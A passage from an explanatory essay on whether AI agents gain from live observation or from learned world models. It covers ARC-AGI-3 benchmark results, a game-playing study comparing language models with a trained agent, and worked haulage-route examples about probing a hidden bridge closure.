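| Claude Opus 4.7 | Semi-private set | 0.18% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public set | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private set | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a lower official score of 7.8%, from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that it avoids provider-specific settings in official scoring to keep comparisons between models fair.

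The third column is therefore the better guide to progress between models. The last two columns compare runs with the same model weights, games and available actions. The model did far better when it could keep what it had already worked out, which suggests that live access helps much less without that memory. Giving Astra its full history had a similar but smaller effect in the ACED tests of simulated production systems.

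How Astra played also bears on Brooks's argument. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

This account rests on how the model behaved, and nobody has edited those rules inside the network to see whether its moves change. But a successful player has good reason to build a world model here. The score penalises unnecessary actions, and a player that can predict a move's effect doesn't have to use an action to find out. Brooks's robots, by contrast, could check their sensors as often as needed without a penalty.

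These games are also easier to handle than a haulage firm's morning, because nothing changes in a turn-based game while the player thinks. Astra's success rate was much lower in ACED, where it found and explained a working fix in 43% of cases. Many of those faults required it to change several controls together.

### A game with nothing hidden

Alaswad and colleagues invented a game called Flux to try to show the advantage of working with an explicit state. It starts with the row of numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2. Two players, the Shrinker and the Amplifier, take turns doubling a number or halving it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total goes above 20. If neither has happened after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins with fewer than three numbers remaining, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

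In a study by Alaswad and colleagues, a language model translated a game's written rules into a simulator, in which a reinforcement-learning agent practised for 30,000 games. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro then each played 200 games against this agent. The agent won 79.0% of the games and the language models won 11.3%. The researchers attribute the other 9.7% to invalid moves.

Nothing in Flux is hidden. The language models received the rules at the start of each session and the current board at every turn, so they had as much information about the position as the trained agent. The experiment therefore can't measure the value of access to a hidden state, although the paper describes the comparison as one between an agent that works with the underlying state and models that work with text.

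It is also unclear whether the language models lost because they lacked the agent's practice. A short hand-written program that looked only one move ahead won all 1,000 of its games as the Amplifier against the trained agent. The language models won between 10 and 16% of their games in the same role against the same opponent. They sometimes chose positions in the row that no longer existed, although the prompt showed the current row.

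The models had the information but struggled to use it, much like the belief-action gap in the matrix games. All three date from 2024 or early 2025, and Alaswad and colleagues present the result as an illustration, not a general comparison. Still, a firm that connects its model to a live feed should test whether the model's orders change correctly when the feed changes.

### Where looking isn't enough

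Sometimes no sensor reports the variable that matters. A camera may show that the barrier is up but not that the road surface is about to give way.

An action can sometimes reveal missing information. Suppose nobody can see the bridge, but the firm sends one lorry the short way early each morning and waits for the result. If it arrives on time, the chance of a closure falls to 1.2%, and the other lorries should follow it. If it arrives late, the chance rises to 45%, and they should go the long way. This reduces the later lorries' chance of being late from 18.5% to 16.5%. The first lorry's chance of being late is 19.8%, slightly higher than the 18.5% it would face on the long way, so the trial is worthwhile even if only one other lorry benefits.

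The result has to arrive in time, though. If the other lorries must leave before the first one reports back, they gain nothing from it that morning. A report also goes out of date sooner when the state changes quickly. With daily probabilities of 0.05 for closing and 0.45 for reopening, the short way would be the better choice for one day after a report that the bridge was open, instead of 11.

Other trials are too slow, expensive or dangerous to run. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that this is now the main obstacle to better agents in fields such as robotics and science. Training a machine-learning model can take days, and validating a scientific discovery can take months. An agent that practises in someone's live computer account might move money or do something else that nobody can undo.

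Slow results also make reinforcement learning unstable. By the time an agent learns how an action turned out, training on other results may have changed the agent a lot. Standard methods correct for this by weighting the result by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If 50 updates each make an action 10% more likely, this ratio exceeds 100, and a few old results can dominate what the agent learns.

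Yang's remedy is nearly the opposite of Brooks's. Agents would practice mostly inside a learned model of the world, and act in the real world only occasionally, to collect data and check their results. The new data would improve both the agent and the model. Such a model could also predict how much time or money an action will take, so that the agent tries quicker or cheaper actions first.

A simulator could let the firm's model practise responding to closures without delaying real lorries, but the model can learn whether the bridge is closed now only by observation. The simulator also has to represent causes correctly, and Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that one trained only on passive observations may not. A model that practised in a simulator built from the dispatcher's logs would learn to avoid the long way.

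Observation has a different weakness when the system reacts to the agent, because acting on a correct report can make it out of date. Suppose the firm has 60 lorries to send on a day when the bridge is open. On the long route, 15% of lorries are late, however many use it. On the short route, over the bridge, the share is 12% plus 0.1 percentage points for each lorry the firm sends that way that day.

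If a model observes a clear road at dawn and sends all 60 lorries the short way, 18% of them will be late. If it keeps observing the road and uses the short way only while that is the better route for the next lorry, it will switch to the long way after 30. By then 15% of lorries are late on either route, so the firm does no better than if it sent them all the long way. The best plan sends only 15 the short way and makes 14.6% late overall. Finding that plan requires an estimate of how much each extra lorry delays the others. The model can't get this from observing a clear road at dawn, but it could learn it by varying the number of lorries sent the short way from day to day and recording what happens.
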